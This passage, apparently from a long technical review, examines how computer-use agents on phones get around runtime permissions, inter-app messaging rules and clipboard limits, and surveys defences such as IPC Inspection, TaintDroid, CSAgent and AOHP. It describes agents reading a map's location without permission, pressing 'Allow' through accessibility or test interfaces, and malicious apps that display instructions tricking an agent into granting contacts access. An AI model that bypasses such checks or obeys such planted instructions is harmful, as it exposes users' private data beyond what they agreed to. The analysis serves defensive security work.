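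Meta's account fits the way these systems work, but it doesn't settle the employee's complaint. A person can agree to notification access during setup without realising that it covers private messages, especially if they later see a separate tool for connecting apps. The permission is named after a phone feature, so the user has to work out which apps' data it exposes. Signal put the text into the notification but had no part in the user's decision to grant access. Two days after the Reuters report, Signal announced default limits on screenshots, which it called "incomplete", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Signal Restricts Screenshots To Block Gemini, Siri AI From Reading Messages* (2026). Those limits would not by themselves prevent messages from being read through notifications.

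Some of the other incidents at Meta are weaker evidence. One employee reported that Muse had volunteered two bank balances in a conversation about fishing, though he had never discussed banking with it. Meta attributed many such messages to hallucination, and Reuters could not establish whether the figures were real. The Signal tests are stronger evidence because the testers reproduced the access themselves. But they asked Muse for the messages, so the tests don't measure how often it reads them unprompted.

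The iPhone result is expected because iOS gives ordinary apps no access to other apps' notifications or controls. Some agents can still expose data on an iPhone, however. In the private-storage scenario of Wu and colleagues, agents operating an iPhone 11 with iOS 27 read the record and typed it into the malicious app in 164 of 175 runs. Such agents generally work from a connected computer, not as an app on the phone.

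## Runtime permission prompts

A storage container protects an app's saved files. Location, contacts and the camera don't belong to any one app, so Android and iOS protect them with runtime permissions, which an app must request from the user while it is running.

### From the request to the recorded grant

Before Android 6.0, users approved all of an app's sensitive permissions at installation. The Android Open Source Project explains that the newer runtime model covers "dangerous" permissions, which expose private data or give control over the device. Android still grants low-risk ones, such as permission to change the wallpaper, without asking.

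Suppose a weather app wants to know where the phone is. According to Android Developers' *Request runtime permissions*, this is roughly what happens:

1. The developer declares the location permission in the app's manifest, a file that lists what the app may request.
2. The user taps a feature that needs the location. The app checks whether it already has the permission and, if not, asks Android to display a dialog.
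3. Android draws the dialog, and the app can't customise it. Since Android 10, a separate system app called the Permission Controller has handled this step.
4. The user answers, and Android records the answer for that app.
5. The app has to check for the permission again at every later use, because the user may have revoked it.

A while-in-use grant lets the weather app get the location only while the app is visible or runs a service that displays a persistent notification. Since Android 11, the dialog for location, microphone and camera has also offered "Only this time", a grant that expires shortly after the user leaves the app. According to Android Developers, if the user denies a permission twice, Android stops showing the dialog for it. Android also resets the permissions of apps that nobody has opened for a few months.

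iPhones follow the same outline. The system draws the dialog, the developer supplies a sentence explaining the request, and for location the user can choose between once, while using the app, and not at all.

Android's prompts are less specific than they look because Android bundles related permissions into groups. Once a user has granted one permission in a group, an app update can add others from that group without a new dialog. *Silent Consent, Persistent Risk* (2026) found that 17% of the apps it examined in more than one version had gained permissions this way, and that the mechanism still works on Android 16.

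Even a perfectly specific prompt relies on two assumptions: that the app holding a permission is the app that benefits from it, and that a person answers the dialog. A computer-use agent can make both false.

### Reading the position off a map

Suppose an agent runs as an Android app without location permission. Android refuses its requests for the phone's location. The agent can instead tap the icon of a map app that has while-in-use location permission. This brings the map app onto the screen, which satisfies the "in use" condition, so the location service gives the map app the phone's position. The map app shows the position as a dot on a street. The agent then takes a screenshot and reads the street name, or taps the dot to bring up an address.

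An agent that reads a map app's screen can learn where the phone is without holding the location permission itself, even though Android has checked the map app's permission correctly. An agent can sidestep other permissions in the same way, though it doesn't always get everything the permission would have given it.

| Permission the agent lacks | App it can operate instead | What it gets | What it doesn't get |
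|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Map app | The position on display | A continuous feed while the map is closed |
| Contacts | Address book | Names and numbers, a screen at a time | The whole list in one request |
| Camera | Camera app | A photo it can view on the screen | The raw video stream |
| Microphone | Voice recorder | Any transcript that the app displays | The sound itself |

The agent is also limited by the permissions the user has granted to other apps. If no app has location access, no app can display the phone's position. If the map app has access only to the approximate location, the agent learns only the approximate location.

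### Permission re-delegation

*Permission Re-Delegation* (Felt, Wang and colleagues, 2011) described this problem long before anyone built such agents. Permission re-delegation, as the paper defines it, occurs when an app with a permission performs a privileged task for an app without it. The paper treats this as a special case of the confused deputy, in which the deputy's authority comes from a permission that the user granted.

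"Permission Re-Delegation: Attacks and Defenses" surveyed 872 Android apps, counting an app as at risk if it held sensitive permissions and had a background component that any other app could call. It found 320 such apps (37%), but did not establish that all of them were exploitable. A closer look at the 16 system apps that came with Android 2.2 found 15 exploitable paths in five of them. For example, the Settings app switched Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and GPS on or off when one of its components received a certain message, and it accepted that message from any app. An app with no permissions could therefore control all three through Settings.

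Their remedy, IPC Inspection, lowers an app's rights when it receives a message from a less privileged app. (IPC stands for inter-process communication.) If a requester R sends a message to a deputy D at time t, the deputy's permissions P become:

Pₜ(D) = Pₜ₋₁(D) ∩ Pₜ₋₁(R)

While the deputy handles a request, it keeps only the permissions that it and the requesting app both hold. If the requesting app has network access, and the deputy has network and location access, the deputy keeps only network access. The rule also applies along a chain of apps, so the requesting app cannot get location access by going through a third app. In tests on a modified version of Android, the rule stopped all the attacks that Felt and colleagues had built.

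The modified Android would not stop the agent in the map example. It lowers permissions on five kinds of event, all of which involve one app starting or contacting a component of another. A tap isn't one of them, because the system delivers it to whichever app is on the screen, and the map app receives no message identifying the agent as the requester.

Opening the map app does involve a message, but it comes from the home-screen launcher. Felt and colleagues exempted the launcher because otherwise every app would lose permissions whenever the user opened it. They also ran requests from other apps in a separate copy of the deputy, so that the copy the user was touching kept its full rights. The agent operates the copy with full rights. IPC Inspection would remove the map app's location permission if the agent's code started the app directly, but the agent can avoid this by tapping the icon.

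"Permission Re-Delegation: Attacks and Defenses" acknowledges a further gap. IPC Inspection controls who can cause an app to use a permission, but not what the app does with data it has obtained legitimately. If the map app is already displaying the position when the agent takes its screenshot, the agent gets the position without causing a new request.

If Android treated an injected tap as a message and reduced the map app's permissions to those the sender also holds, the map would stop working for blind people who operate it with a screen reader, because a screen reader doesn't need location permission and so wouldn't normally have it. Giving the screen reader every permission would fix the map, but the rule would then remove no permissions. A general-purpose agent would pose the same dilemma.

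### Who presses "Allow"?

The agent doesn't always have to work around a permission. It may be able to grant one, either to itself or to another app.

*A11y Attacks* (Jang, Song and colleagues, 2014) explains that an operating system usually represents consent as an input event, such as a click on a button, and assumes that a person produced it. Accessibility features break this assumption by letting software produce the same event. The paper reports twelve attacks across Windows 8.1, Ubuntu 13.10, iOS 6 and Android 4.4, several of which bypassed a consent mechanism or an app sandbox. All these versions are now obsolete, and Android at least has since changed the relevant rules.

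Developers can protect a button against tapjacking, the use of false overlays, with an attribute that makes the button ignore touches when another window covers it. *Don't allow tapjacking permisisoncontroller* (Severson, 2020), a change to Android's source code, applied this attribute throughout the Permission Controller.

Google later made the attribute restrict accessibility services as well. Manuel and Clifford (2025) explain in *Enhancing Android security* that Android now treats any view with tapjacking protection as sensitive. An accessibility service can neither read nor operate a sensitive view unless its developer has declared it an accessibility tool. An agent's developer could falsely declare this, but Google Play would reject the app and Play Protect, Google's malware scanner, would block it on users' phones.

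Together, these changes imply that an ordinary agent's accessibility service can't press "Allow" in a permission dialog. The same should apply to the pages where users change permissions later, since these also belong to the Permission Controller. Both conclusions are inferred from source code and documentation, not from a test on a phone.

This protection is also less certain on older versions of Android. Microsoft's *View.AccessibilityDataSensitiveAuto Field*, which reproduces Android's documentation, dates the rule to Android 14, while Google presents it as a defence in Android 16. The original rule's source code filters requests made through the accessibility tree, such as "press this button", but a service can also tap at screen coordinates without using the tree. The Android Developers guide to tapjacking describes the Android 16 version as protecting against injected clicks too, so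 this gap may have existed only from Android 14 until Android 16.

The debugging connection has no such obstacle. Norman's *Merge changes from topic "reland-a11y-adp"*, the code change that introduced the rule, classifies Android's own testing interface as an accessibility tool. Testers need this because an automated test would otherwise get stuck at the first permission dialog. Android Developers' *Write automated tests with UI Automator* describes a function that waits for the dialog and presses "Allow" or "Deny". A test can also skip the dialog and grant a permission with a command listed in Android Developers' *UiAutomation*.

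Apple's testing framework similarly lets a test respond to system alerts, including permission requests, so an agent that uses the framework to operate an iPhone from a Mac can answer those requests.

| How the agent operates the phone | Can it press "Allow"? |
|---|---|
| Android accessibility service, not declared as a tool | Probably not on Android 16 or later |
| Android accessibility service, declared as a tool | Yes |
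| Android debugging connection | Yes, and it can grant permissions without the dialog |
| Assistant preinstalled by the phone's maker | Depends on the maker |
| Ordinary iPhone app | No |
| Mac connected to an iPhone, using Apple's testing tools | Yes |

The entry for preinstalled assistants is vague because they may not use accessibility services. *ActReal* (2026) describes system agents that inject input directly, using permissions that Android reserves for software signed by the phone's maker. The rule about accessibility tools doesn't cover direct injection, so the maker has to decide which dialogs its assistant may answer.

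### When the agent says yes

An agent that can press "Allow" has a reason to do so, because the dialog blocks its task. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) studies this problem without assuming an attacker. Apps often request more permissions than they need, and the agent approves them to finish its task. The agent can read the dialog but lacks what the paper calls "permission literacy," the skill of checking whether the task requires the permission.

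A malicious app can also trick the agent into granting it a permission. Wu and colleagues describe an attack in which the app displays instructions to tap "Enable Contacts" and then select "Allow" in the system's dialog. Once the agent has done this, the app reads the contacts through Android's normal interface, without further help from the agent.

Granting a permission is worse than carrying data from one app to another, because the effect outlasts the task. If an agent grants a shopping app access to contacts instead of copying in one phone number, the app can read the whole address book, including entries the user adds later, until someone revokes the permission or Android resets it. An app update may also add other permissions from the same group.

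An agent can also deny a permission that the owner wants to grant. If it taps "Deny" twice, Android treats the denial as permanent and won't show the dialog again. The owner may not know why a video-calling app never asks for the camera, and will have to find the setting by hand.

### Where a tap is not enough

Some permissions require more than a tap on "Allow". Android classes access to text messages and call logs as "hard-restricted", which means an app can't receive it unless the app's installer, such as the Play Store, has allowlisted the permission for that app. The Android Open Source Project states that users can't allowlist a permission themselves, so an agent limited to what the user can do on the screen shouldn't be able to either.

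The standard permission dialogs on Android and iPhones require neither a passcode nor a biometric check, but sideloaded apps may be an exception. *SendMessageDirect / MessageReceived*, a discussion on a forum for hobbyist developers, describes an Android 16 menu option called "Allow restricted settings", which requires a PIN or fingerprint before the user can grant access to text messages. A forum post is weak evidence for how all phones behave.

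Apps often ask for a biometric check, for instance before a bank transfer. The system waits for a match from the fingerprint sensor or face camera, which injected taps cannot supply. A passcode is weaker protection because software that has the code could type it if the screen accepts injected input. An accessibility service may have recorded the code, as in the older Android versions that Kalysch and colleagues tested.

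The protection a fingerprint prompt gives depends largely on when the app shows it. If a banking app requires a fingerprint only at sign-in, the agent can do anything in the app once the owner has signed in. Asking again for each transfer and displaying the amount and recipient gives the owner a chance to notice that something is wrong, but the app has to opt in to this.

### Does switching the agent on count as consent?

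One could reply that none of this bypasses the user's consent, because the user switched the agent on, accepted a warning that it could read the screen and act in other apps, and then gave it a task. Meta defended Muse similarly by pointing to the permissions that users had granted. People also delegate to each other this way. Someone who hands their phone to a friend and asks for directions home doesn't expect the friend to request permission to see their location on the map.

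The reply works for access the task obviously needs. If the user asks how far it is to the station, reading the user's position off the map is part of answering, and a separate location prompt for the agent would add little.

It works less well as a general defence. A runtime prompt names an app and a resource, appears at a particular moment, and may offer a time limit. The switch for an accessibility service has none of this detail. Someone with 40 apps that each request three permissions has made up to 120 decisions, and turning on the switch lets the agent benefit from every permission they granted. Android abandoned install-time consent partly to give users more context for each decision. The switch brings back the older model in a more extreme form, since the old installation screen at least listed the permissions an app would get.

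The user may even have refused the specific permission. Suppose the agent asked for location access during setup and the user tapped "Deny". If the agent then reads the user's location from the map, though the user hasn't asked for anything that involves it, a general consent has overridden a specific refusal, which is hard to justify.

A user who turns on the agent agrees to let it see their contacts, but not to let it share them with other apps. When the agent presses "Allow" on a shopping app's prompt for contacts, it gives that app access the user never agreed to.

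Some evidence suggests that people don't regard the initial grant as final. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) found that users were significantly less willing to grant permissions after an agent had made a mistake. The study describes consent to agents as a continuous evaluation of trust, which a single switch can't capture. It also noted that users' instructions often reveal what they want to allow the agent to do. This supports a limited version of the reply, in which consent comes from the task and covers what the task requires.

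Automatically checking the agent's actions against the user's request would be better than asking the user before every step. Asking each time would restore specific consent, but it would defeat the purpose of having an agent, and people who see too many prompts tend to approve them without reading.

### Access control on the agent's actions

*Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents CSAgent, an operating system service that checks each action before the agent can carry it out. Its rules depend on what the user asked for and on the current circumstances, whereas ordinary permissions depend on which app requests access.

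Each app has a file of rules called a context space. It lists the app's functions, the reasons a user might have for wanting each one, and the conditions that must hold in each case. CSAgent allows harmless functions, such as reading the time, and requires the user's confirmation for dangerous ones, such as resetting the system. Everything in between is conditional. For a function performed under intent i, with the current circumstances recorded in a context vector CV, the action goes ahead only if:

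∀ rule ∈ P(i): validate(rule.constraint, CV) = true

Every rule for that intent must hold. One of the paper's examples is deleting a file. If the user asked to remove a specific file, the request must mention that file, and the file must not be critical to the system. If the user asked for a general clean-up of temporary files, the file must be in a temporary folder and old enough.

A language model writes the rules while the app is in development, and developers can review them. Gong and colleagues preferred this to generating rules during the task, which is slower and less predictable. When they had a model write rules for the same functions several times, the versions' average similarity was only 0.76, even with the model's randomness set to zero.

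On a phone, CSAgent also has to work out what a tap means. It takes the coordinates, finds the element at that position in the accessibility tree, and looks up the corresponding function. Another language model extracts the intent from the user's original request while the agent is still planning its first step. That model doesn't use the screen content the agent reads later, so text in a malicious web page shouldn't be able to change the intent. If a rule fails, CSAgent can ask the user or give the agent a hint about what went wrong.

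Gong and colleagues tested CSAgent on three benchmarks and compared it with an agent that generates its rules at runtime.

| Benchmark | What the agent uses | Attacks that succeeded with runtime rules | Attacks that succeeded with CSAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Programming interfaces | 4.82% | 1.97% |
| AgentBench | Command line | 1.00% | 0.11% |
| AndroidWorld | Phone screen | 5.09% | 1.21% |

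Without any protection, 47.18% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded. The three attack success rates with CSAgent have a geometric mean of 0.64%, and subtracting this from 100% gives the paper's headline figure of 99.36% of attacks blocked. CSAgent increased the time taken by 6.83% on average and reduced the share of tasks completed by 9.33%.

The AndroidWorld result matters most for screen-reading agents, but the test was fairly easy. Gong and colleagues paired user requests with actions that didn't match them and counted how many of those actions CSAgent allowed. An attacker who knows the rules would look for harmful actions that do match the request.

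CSAgent also considerably reduced the share of tasks the agent completed, which the averages don't show. During the AgentDojo attacks, the agent completed 53.75% of its users' tasks without protection and 35.48% with CSAgent. In the part of the benchmark set in the chat program Slack, the figure fell from 64.76% to 18.10%. CSAgent treated online content as untrusted and stopped when a task depended on it. These losses are probably an upper estimate, because the test ended a task at the first failed check. A real user could have approved the step, though each approval would add another prompt.

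The paper includes a proof that CSAgent never executes an unsafe operation. But for conditional functions, the paper defines "safe" as satisfying the rules, so the proof shows that CSAgent enforces its rules without establishing whether those rules are adequate.

The approach looks promising for permission dialogs. A rule for the "Allow" button could require that the user's request involve both the app and the resource, so that "navigate home" would permit location for the map app but not contacts for a shopping app. Google or the phone's maker could write this rule once for the Permission Controller, without relying on app developers. Rules for other apps are harder to produce, because CSAgent's tools need an app's source code to determine what its buttons do, and most commercial developers don't publish theirs.

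CSAgent would do less to stop an agent from reading the position on the map. On a phone, its functions are interactions with screen elements, such as pressing a button, and don't include looking at a screenshot. A rule could stop the agent from opening the map app for a task unrelated to location, but if the map is already open, the agent can read the position without triggering any rule.

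## Intents and other mediated messages between apps

Android and iOS let apps send each other messages, which the system delivers. A health app can't write an appointment directly into a chat app's files, even with runtime permissions. A computer-use agent can move the same information by reading the screen and injecting input, without sending a message between the apps.

### An Android intent, from sender to receiver

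An intent is a message that an Android app uses to request an action from another app or pass it data. It goes to a component, a part of an app that Android can start separately, such as a screen. Google distinguishes explicit intents, which name the receiving component, from implicit ones, which only describe the requested action.

Suppose the health app has a "Share" button, and the phone's owner taps it next to the cardiology appointment.

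1. The health app creates an implicit intent. It contains an action ("send"), a data type (plain text) and the text "Cardiology, 14 January, 10:20".
2. Android compares the intent with the intent filters of the installed apps. A filter is an entry in an app's manifest that lists the actions, data types and categories a component accepts, and the intent has to match on all three.
3. Android checks whether the component is "exported", meaning open to other apps. Since Android 12, the system refuses to install an app that has intent filters but doesn't declare this setting.
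4. The receiving app's developer may also require senders to hold a certain permission. If so, Android turns away any sender without it.
5. If several apps qualify, Android displays a list and the owner picks the chat app. The health app's developer can force this list to appear every time, so that no app becomes the default.
6. Android starts the chat app's sharing screen and gives it the intent.

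An explicit intent names its receiver, so there is no search for matching apps and no list for the user to choose from. Android delivers it regardless of the receiver's filters, though the exported setting and any required permission still apply. Apps can therefore exchange messages without the user choosing anything, if both developers have allowed it.

Text fits inside an intent, but a photo or a PDF usually doesn't, so the sending app can include a content URI, an address that gives the receiver temporary access to one file. Google's *FileProvider* explains that the developer must list in advance the directories the app may share from. The sender then chooses whether the receiver can read the file, write to it, or both. Access ends when the receiving app closes the screens it opened for the task. Under the older method, the sender loosened the file's own permissions, which opened it to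 every app until someone changed them back. Google calls that method "fundamentally insecure". Ending temporary access doesn't delete any copy the receiver has already made.

### URL schemes, the share sheet and extensions on iPhones

iOS has no general-purpose way for apps from different developers to talk to each other directly, according to OWASP's *MASTG-KNOW-0078*, part of a testing guide from a non-profit that works on software security. It offers several narrower channels instead.

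The simplest mediated message on iOS uses a URL scheme. An app registers a prefix, such as "examplebank:", and iOS opens that app when another app follows an address that starts with the prefix. The rest of the address can carry a small amount of data. Two apps can register the same prefix, so the data may go to the wrong app. Universal links are safer because they depend on a web domain that the developer controls.

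People mostly share text, photos and files through the share sheet, the panel of destinations that appears after they tap "Share". Many of those destinations are app extensions, small programs that are packaged inside one app and can be opened from others. According to Apple's *Supporting extensions in iOS, iPadOS, macOS, and visionOS*, an extension runs in its own memory. The extension and the app that opened it can't read each other's files, and they communicate only through the system. Permissions don't pass between them. If the health app can read the owner's contacts, the chat app's extension doesn't gain that access when the health app opens it, which rules out one form of permission re-delegation.

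Apps from the same developer are an exception. They can join an "app group" and share files and databases without the user doing anything.

### What mediation provides

Data sent through an intent or another mediated message has a definite recipient and includes only what the sender put in. The transfer also passes through the system, which can refuse it and could keep a record of it.

Mediation still provides only modest protection. Android matches an intent by its declared type, so an intent declared as plain text could contain an appointment or a card number. After delivery, the receiving app can use the text for any purpose.

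An agent's taps have no definite recipient, because the display can change before they arrive. Qian, Qian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mind the Gap* that agents don't verify which app receives their input. A tap meant for a chat app can therefore land in a shopping app, which can't happen to an intent addressed to the chat app.

### A one-time code

Suppose an agent is signing its user in to a banking app. The bank texts the user the code 481920. The agent opens the messaging app, reads the code, returns to the banking app and types it in.

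The table compares this with a transfer by intent. It assumes, for the sake of comparison, that both developers had built one.

| Point in the transfer | With an intent | When the agent types the code |
|---|---|---|
| The messaging app offers the code | Possible only if its developer wrote this function | The app displays the message as usual, and the agent reads it |
| Android looks for a receiver | It delivers nothing if the banking app accepts no such text | Android doesn't look for one |
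| Android checks the exported setting | It refuses if the component is closed to other apps | The code field accepts input from whoever operates the screen |
| Android checks the sender's permission | It refuses if the messaging app lacks one that the bank requires | The keystrokes don't identify the messaging app as the source |
| Someone picks the receiving app | The user does, if several apps qualify | The agent does |
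| The data arrives | The banking app gets the code, and Android could record both apps and the time | The banking app gets the code, and the agent has also seen the rest of the message |

Mediation is therefore sidestepped. Android would enforce each of these rules on an intent, but the agent never sends one that contains the code. (The agent could also copy and paste the code, which brings in the clipboard's own restrictions.)

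If a fraudulent app had displayed the request for a code, a share list would at least have shown the user that app's name before sending the code. That is little protection against a convincing fake, but an agent that reads the code from the screen and enters it into the app skips even this step.

### Following the data with TaintDroid

A system could also label sensitive data and track it wherever it goes. *TaintDroid* (Enck, Gilbert and colleagues, 2010) presents a modified Android that does this. When an app reads the phone's location, for example, TaintDroid labels the value as location data. It copies the label when the app calculates with the value, saves it or sends it to another app. If labeled data reaches the network, TaintDroid logs the kind of data, the app and the destination, but doesn't block the transfer.

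Next to each variable, TaintDroid stores a 32-bit tag, with one bit for each kind of sensitive data. Tracking every value inside a message would be slow, so each message gets a single tag T. For a message m that contains values v₁ to vₙ:

T(m) = T(v₁) ∪ T(v₂) ∪ … ∪ T(vₙ)

Every value the receiver takes out of the message then gets T(m). If an app sends a username and a location together, the username also comes out marked as location data. This made the IMSI, a subscriber identifier, impractical to track. It contains country and network codes that Android uses constantly, so its mark spread to large amounts of unrelated data, and Enck and colleagues turned off IMSI tracking for their experiments.

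With that exception, TaintDroid worked well on ordinary apps. In tests on 30 popular apps, it flagged 105 transmissions of marked data, of which the researchers judged 37 clearly legitimate. The other 68 were potential misuse and came from 20 of the apps. Half of the 30 apps sent the user's location to advertising servers. TaintDroid slowed a processor-heavy benchmark by 14%. *TaintDroid* (Enck, Gilbert and colleagues, 2014) describes an extended version, adapted to a newer and faster Android runtime, that had an overhead of up to 32%.

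If the messaging app sent the one-time code to the banking app in an intent, the mark would travel with the code. When an agent instead reads the code from the screen and enters it into the banking app, tracking breaks in at least two places.

TaintDroid first loses track of marked data when text becomes pixels. It tracks variables, messages and files, but Enck and colleagues note that it doesn't monitor the native graphics libraries that draw the screen. A screenshot shows the digits 481920 but has no record that they came from a marked message. Marking the whole screen, as an earlier system called PRECIP did, would also treat the time of day and the names of the apps as sensitive. The mark might survive at this step if the agent uses the accessibility tree, because Android sends it the text in messages between processes, which TaintDroid tracks.

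Tracking the code is harder when the model runs remotely. TaintDroid would log the code as it left the phone, but Enck and colleagues state that the system can't track information that leaves the phone and returns in a network reply. The model's reply, an instruction to type 481920, therefore arrives as new data with no mark.

Running the model on the phone would remove the network but solve only part of the problem. In principle, everything in a language model's context can influence each word it produces, so a tracker that followed this influence faithfully would soon mark all of the model's output as sensitive, much as happened with the IMSI.

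### AppFunctions

Google and Apple are both building ways for an agent to ask an app to do something without using its screen. With these, the operating system again delivers the request as a message.

On Android 16 or later, developers can offer AppFunctions, which Google's *Overview of AppFunctions* describes as tools that agents can discover and call. The developer writes a function, such as "create task", and describes what it does and what inputs it needs. Android indexes the functions of all installed apps. An agent searches the index for a function that fits the user's request and supplies the inputs. The app then runs its own code.

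When an agent calls an app's functions instead of operating its screen, the developer again has a say in what the agent can do, because the app offers only the functions its developer has written. Android can also check which app is making the call. An app can call its own functions freely, but to call another app's it needs a permission that Android grants only to authorised system assistants. Independent agents therefore can't call other apps' functions, just as they can't use the accessibility service under Android 17's Advanced Protection.

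The functions cover only part of the path between apps. In one of Google's examples, the user asks an assistant to find a noodle recipe in Lisa's email and add the ingredients to a shopping list. The assistant calls the email app's search function, picks out the ingredients, and calls a function of the shopping-list app. Android can check the caller on both calls, but in between, the email is in the assistant's context, and the assistant decides what to pass on.

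AppFunctions are also at an early stage. In May 2026 Google had opened the connection to Gemini only to trusted testers, in a private preview. According to its overview, Google now invites developers to apply for a preview programme, in which only the testers on an app's list can use the app's connection to Gemini until that connection is published. For apps without AppFunctions, Google provides a fallback that operates their ordinary screens and requires no work from the developer, according to daily.dev's *Google unveils AppFunctions to connect AI agents and Android apps*.

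This fallback weakens AppFunctions as a safeguard. If a bank chooses not to offer a function for entering codes, an assistant can't enter them through AppFunctions, but one with screen access can still open the app and type them.

### App Intents

App Intents, the developer-written actions through which Apple planned to let Siri operate apps, are further along. In June 2026 Apple presented a new version of Siri for iOS 27 and introduced schemas, standard templates for actions such as deleting a photo or creating a timer. Apple's *Secure your app* explains that when an action adopts a schema, it becomes available to Siri's model.

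Before such an action runs, iOS estimates its risk by combining the system's current state with fixed information about the side effects of the action's schema, such as destroying data or sending it elsewhere. If the risk is high, the action runs only if the user confirms it. Even setting a timer can require confirmation, because the assistant can give the timer a text label, and a label written under an attacker's influence could affect a later conversation in which Siri lists the timers.

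Each schema also determines whether the phone must be unlocked. Developers can make this requirement stricter, but if they loosen it, the app will not compile.

Apple gives the system more control over transfers between apps than Google does. In a question session for developers, Apple (2026) described a "system orchestrator" that can combine actions from many apps. Only the system receives the content that an app adds to the phone's search index. Developers use an interface called Transferable to choose which data their app exports and which it accepts. This is close to the older rule that both developers must agree before their apps share data.

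The main limit of the new Siri integration is that it requires a schema, and Apple has written schemas only for certain kinds of app. Developers of other apps can use general schemas for searching and for opening items, or register fixed phrases that trigger an action. One participant in the session noted that Apple has no schema for finance, so the banking half of the one-time-code example doesn't obviously fit into the system. A post on Apple's developer forum, *Confused about App Intents integration in iOS27*, complains that even the hiking app in Apple's own sample code fits none of the published categories, so a user couldn't ask Siri to compare two trails.

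In another forum post, *Enhancement*, a developer requests a policy check before every action, partly to address unauthorised movement of data across app boundaries. The check could allow the action, warn about it, refuse it or ask for confirmation, and would leave a record on the phone that someone can inspect afterwards. Apple's risk check already does part of this, but the developer wants a general mechanism.

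An ordinary iPhone app can't operate other apps' screens, so independent agents on the phone can't use an app that has no schema. On Android, any agent with an accessibility service can still operate an app without AppFunctions through its screen.

### AOHP

AOHP, the modified Android that replaces sensitive values with placeholders, deals with the screen route itself. Zhao and colleagues place it in the tradition of TaintDroid, which lets the app have the real value and tries to track where it goes. AOHP instead keeps the real value from the agent, so the flows that TaintDroid fails to track matter much less.

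In the one-time-code example, AOHP would work roughly as follows, provided that it recognised the code as sensitive:

1. Before the agent reads the messaging app's screen, AOHP stores 481920 in a protected vault. The agent receives a placeholder that gives the type of data and an identifier.
2. The agent opens the banking app and asks to enter the placeholder in the code field. If the model is remote, the placeholder is all that the server receives.
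3. A trusted part of the system, the vault executor, checks the request. It considers where the value came from, the purpose, the destination, how sensitive the action is, and whether the user has approved it.
4. If the rules require approval, AOHP asks the user and can name the source, the purpose and the destination.
5. The executor fills in the field directly, and the value keeps the marker that AOHP uses to track it.

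This restores most of what an intent would have provided. The data has a definite recipient, only the code moves, and the system can refuse the transfer and keeps a record of its path. The approval can be more informative than a share list, which gives no reason for the transfer. The executor can also compare, format or combine hidden values, so the agent can do some work with data it can't read.

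Zhao and colleagues tested AOHP on 30 tasks in real apps, using an agent called OpenClaw. The average completion rate, which gives partial credit for unfinished tasks, was 75.56%, compared with 54.44% on standard Android. On the 11 tasks the agent fully solved on both systems, total time fell from 33.94 to 18.93 minutes. These gains come largely from AOHP's other features, such as structured descriptions of the screen and a buffer that catches short-lived notifications. The results suggest that the protections don't severely hinder the agent, but completion rates and times don't measure security.

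The evidence on security is much thinner. Zhao and colleagues built a payment app for the purpose and annotated its sensitive fields, then ran five checks:

- The agent saw references in place of account, card, phone and transaction details.
- Harmless controls and files needed no extra approval.
- Transfers, payment confirmations and sharing of sensitive files required consent.
- AOHP refused requests that its policy didn't cover.
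- It masked sensitive fields in transaction notifications.

AOHP passed all five, which shows that the mechanism works when a developer has marked everything correctly. Most existing apps have no such annotations, so AOHP has to detect their sensitive content by rules. Zhao and colleagues don't report how often those rules miss something. In one of their 30 tasks, which is close to the example here, the agent waits for a bank's login code to arrive by text message and writes it in a notes app. But the security checks used only the payment app, so they don't show whether the agent saw that code in plain text.

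Card numbers and login codes should be the easiest to detect because they have a recognisable format. An entry such as "Cardiology, 14 January, 10:20" looks like any other calendar entry but reveals something about the owner's health. If AOHP hid every entry of this kind, the agent could hardly manage a calendar.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that AOHP needs better support for apps that draw their own interfaces or resist automation. They note that its protection depends on approvals that users can understand "without excessive interruption". AOHP is a separate version of Android, so its protections reach ordinary phones only if Google or a phone maker adopts them.

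## Clipboard restrictions

An agent that moves a login code from one app to another can copy and paste it instead of typing it. All apps share the clipboard, which Apple calls the pasteboard. An app that copies text there doesn't specify a recipient, so protection depends on which apps the system lets read the clipboard, and when.

Phones used to let almost any app read the clipboard. Google's *Secure Clipboard Handling* notes that before Android 10, apps running in the background could access what the user copied in the app on the screen. iPhone apps could read the pasteboard as soon as they opened. In *Pasteboard Privacy Preview in macOS 15.4* (2025), a post on the developer Michael Tsai's blog, former Apple employee Miguel Arroz recalls that Facebook's iPhone app did this and offered to post any web address it found. Users could see that feature at work, but other apps could collect copied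 passwords and card numbers without their knowledge.

### The rules on Android

In Android 10, released in 2019, Google limited clipboard reading to the default keyboard and the app that has focus, meaning the one that receives the user's input. Other apps get an empty result. They also can't check whether the clipboard contains text or an image, according to Android source code included in AICP, a modified version of Android. XDA Developers' *RIP Clipboard Managers* tested the change before release and found that clipboard managers, which keep a history of copied items, could no longer read the clipboard.

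Android 12 (2021) added a short message, such as "Notes pasted from your clipboard", that appears when an app reads the clipboard. Google's *Copy and paste* lists three exceptions: an app reading text it copied itself, an app that has already read text from the same source app, and an app that requests only a description of the contents. The message doesn't block anything, and users can turn it off.

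Android 13 (2022) introduced an on-screen preview of what the user has just copied. The preview would show copied passwords, so Google requires developers to flag sensitive text, which Android then hides in the preview. The flag affects only the display. A comment in Android's source code, reproduced in e Foundation's version of the system, calls it "essentially a rendering hint" that adds no security to the data. Android 13 also clears the clipboard automatically, after about an hour according to 9to5Google's *Android 13 will automatically clear your clipboard after about an hour* (2022).

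### The rules on iPhones and Macs

Android's main rule depends on which app has focus, while iOS looks for signs that the user chose to paste. According to Apple's *UIPasteboard* documentation, since iOS 14 (2020) the system has notified the user when an app gets another app's content without "user intent". It infers intent from actions such as tapping a system control or pressing Command-V.

iOS 16 (2022) went further and made apps wait for permission. If an app tries to read the pasteboard on its own initiative, iOS names both apps and asks the user whether to allow the paste. *UIPasteBoard's privacy change in iOS 16* lists three actions that avoid this prompt: choosing "Paste" from the menu over a text field, pressing Command-V on a keyboard, and tapping a paste button that the system supplies. Apple's *UIPasteControl* describes that button, which was new in iOS 16. MacRumors' *iOS 16.1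 Introduces New Copy-and-Paste Permission Settings on Per-App Basis* (2022) reported the next change, which lets users set a lasting answer for each app.

Macs have been more permissive. According to Apple's *NSPasteboard*, all running apps share one pasteboard server, and they have traditionally been able to read it without asking. In April 2025, Apple's *AppKit updates* announced an alert, similar to the one on iPhones, that would appear when an app read the pasteboard and the user hadn't just done something related to pasting. Users would also be able to allow or deny access for each app. Even an app set to "deny" would get the contents if the user explicitly chose to paste, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *What has Apple added in advance of macOS 16?* (2025).

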